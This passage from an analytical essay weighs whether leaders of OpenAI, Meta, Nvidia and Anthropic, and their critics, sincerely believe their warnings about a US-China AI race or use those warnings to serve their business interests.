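OpenAI's worst example is from 2017, when Altman told intelligence officials that the company needed billions of public dollars to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", The New Yorker reported. When they asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*.

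Altman offered no evidence, proposed funding his own company as the remedy, and was speaking to people unusually well placed to check his claim. No public evidence of the Chinese project he described has emerged since. Futurism writes that an official who looked into the claim thought Altman had made it all up, but the official's quoted words, "just being used as a sales pitch", are weaker than that. China did publish a national AI plan that July, so Altman may have exaggerated something real. The official was also inferring Altman's motive, and the public learned of that view years later.

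OpenAI's later record is mixed. Altman proposed licensing powerful models in 2023, then told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had much more to lose from licensing, but DeepSeek had also shown that the American lead was small, and either could explain the change. The company's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" includes a date but describes only an aim, so it would still be true if China failed. OpenAI did give up some revenue when it blocked Chinese access to its API in 2024, and in 2026 Altman backed the call to slow down.

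Meta does worst on the question about changing interests. In a 2019 speech at Georgetown University, Zuckerberg said that Facebook had tried to enter China and failed, and that this left it freer to speak out. His criticism of China became stronger after the business opportunity was gone. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told the Senate that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI to help China outcompete American companies. Meta denied this, and one former employee's testimony isn't enough to establish it.

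Meta's remedies also fit the threat poorly. It has used China to argue against antitrust bills, facial-recognition rules and AI laws, which have little in common beyond Meta's opposition to them. Rendall and his co-authors report that in August 2026 Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Yet for years Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, which helped Chinese developers. Zuckerberg defended this in 2024 by saying that China would probably steal closed models anyway. Meta also earned about $18 billion from customers in China in 2024, mostly advertisers, and has shown little sign of wanting to give up that revenue.

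### Nvidia

Huang's position on China has always suited Nvidia's sales, so we can't tell whether he would keep it if his interests changed. He went on defending H200 sales to China in 2026, when they were tiny, but he could have done so from conviction or because he hoped to win back a market he had valued at $50 billion a year.

Huang softened his prediction to "nanoseconds behind" in November 2025, only hours after making it, according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks*. Nothing about Chinese AI had changed in between. He probably revised the statement because the first version caused trouble, so the correction is little evidence of which version he believed.

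Nvidia's lobbying doesn't entirely match its public position either. Huang says Americans should get the most advanced chips first, but Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required something close to that. Nvidia said the act would solve a problem that didn't exist, because its sales abroad never deprived American customers. If that is true, the act would have cost Nvidia little.

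### Anthropic

In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, Nathan Leamer accuses Anthropic of "manipulating genuine geopolitical risks" to justify rules that would cement its market dominance. Anthropic's paper *2028* ranks the intelligence of models above their adoption and distribution, which Leamer thinks is convenient for a company that sells expensive closed models. He also thinks Anthropic's warnings about open weights would lead to restrictions on cheaper rivals.

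Leamer has an interest too. He runs Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped launch. His charge still deserves checking. The paper recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI. It doesn't recommend domestic testing rules or limits on American open-weight models, though Anthropic has backed testing rules elsewhere. Leamer is right that the policy would help Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models are cheap competition, distillation copies its products, and chips Nvidia can't sell to China may go to American buyers. This is good evidence that Anthropic has an interest, but it doesn't show that the security argument is a pretext.

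Anthropic has given up revenue for its position. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) noted that Chinese companies were still getting access through foreign subsidiaries, and barred majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they were based. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's revenue was then about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been 4%. But the estimate was the company's own, and the ban also made its models harder to distill and gained it support in Washington.

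Anthropic was more flexible about the Gulf. Dario Amodei had often warned that AI could strengthen authoritarian governments. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which WIRED obtained, he said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and conceded that this would probably enrich dictators. He was candid with staff about the conflict, but the company still relaxed a principle when it needed capital.

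Of the four companies, Anthropic made the forecasts that are easiest to check. In May 2026, it wrote that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened chip controls and stopped distillation, and predicted a lead of only a few months if it didn't. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2028 forecasts will be hard to score if Washington adopts only half of the policy.

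In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding accuses Anthropic of moving its deadline, because Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's new paper used 2028. But Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which would still be true if they came in 2027, so the charge is weaker than it looks. Ding makes a better point when he writes that many of the people best able to criticise the paper work for Anthropic or hope to, which makes their agreement or silence less informative.

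### Critics of the race argument

Critics also have funders and aims. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which works on catastrophic risks from AI and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy. Transformer's history criticises the thinking behind that policy, so its conclusions don't simply follow its funder's past grants, though they favour cooperation on AI safety, which the foundation wants.

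An article in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less military foreign policy, claims that race rhetoric has caused a near-total block on meaningful federal legislation. That overstates what the evidence can show, since most bills fail anyway. Lobbyists can exaggerate the threat from China, and their critics can do the same with the threat from lobbyists.

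Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. Opponents could call this a conflict of interest, but readers can check his figures on American regulation. His claim that the race argument persists "because it serves powerful interests" needs the same care as Leamer's charge against Anthropic, because it may explain why people repeat the argument but can't show that the argument is wrong.

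Critics are also vague about dates. "China isn't racing to AGI" has no deadline, so a critic can defend it until it is plainly false, though that became harder as Chinese companies took up self-improving AI in 2026. Rendall and his co-authors did better by writing that China does not "yet" appear bent on superintelligence, but that wording is also hard to prove wrong. Ding does better still by suggesting that AI may take ten years or more to change national power. He has spent years arguing that technologies spread slowly, so he too has a reputation to protect. One reader objected that he gives too little thought to self-improving AI.

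### Where the tests give no verdict

The tests can't separate belief from interest when both have always given a person reason to issue the same warning. People who think AI will decide the balance of power are more likely to found AI companies, and then they profit if others agree. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned of a race to superintelligence and started a fund that, according to Transformer, now manages over $1.5 billion. His actions are consistent with either sincere belief or cynicism.

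Some speakers also deceive themselves. Thrall and Cramer describe "motivated" biases, which protect a person's ego or justify past decisions. These biases let leaders who look self-serving sincerely believe that they are acting for the nation. A self-deceived executive could easily pass the test of private statements, because their private memos would match their public speeches.

Sincerity matters most when outsiders can't check a claim, as with secret intelligence or an unreleased model. Otherwise, asking for evidence is usually better than guessing at motives. A senator who doubts Huang on smuggling can demand Nvidia's customer records, and one who doubts Amodei on chips can ask independent engineers how much computing power Chinese laboratories have.
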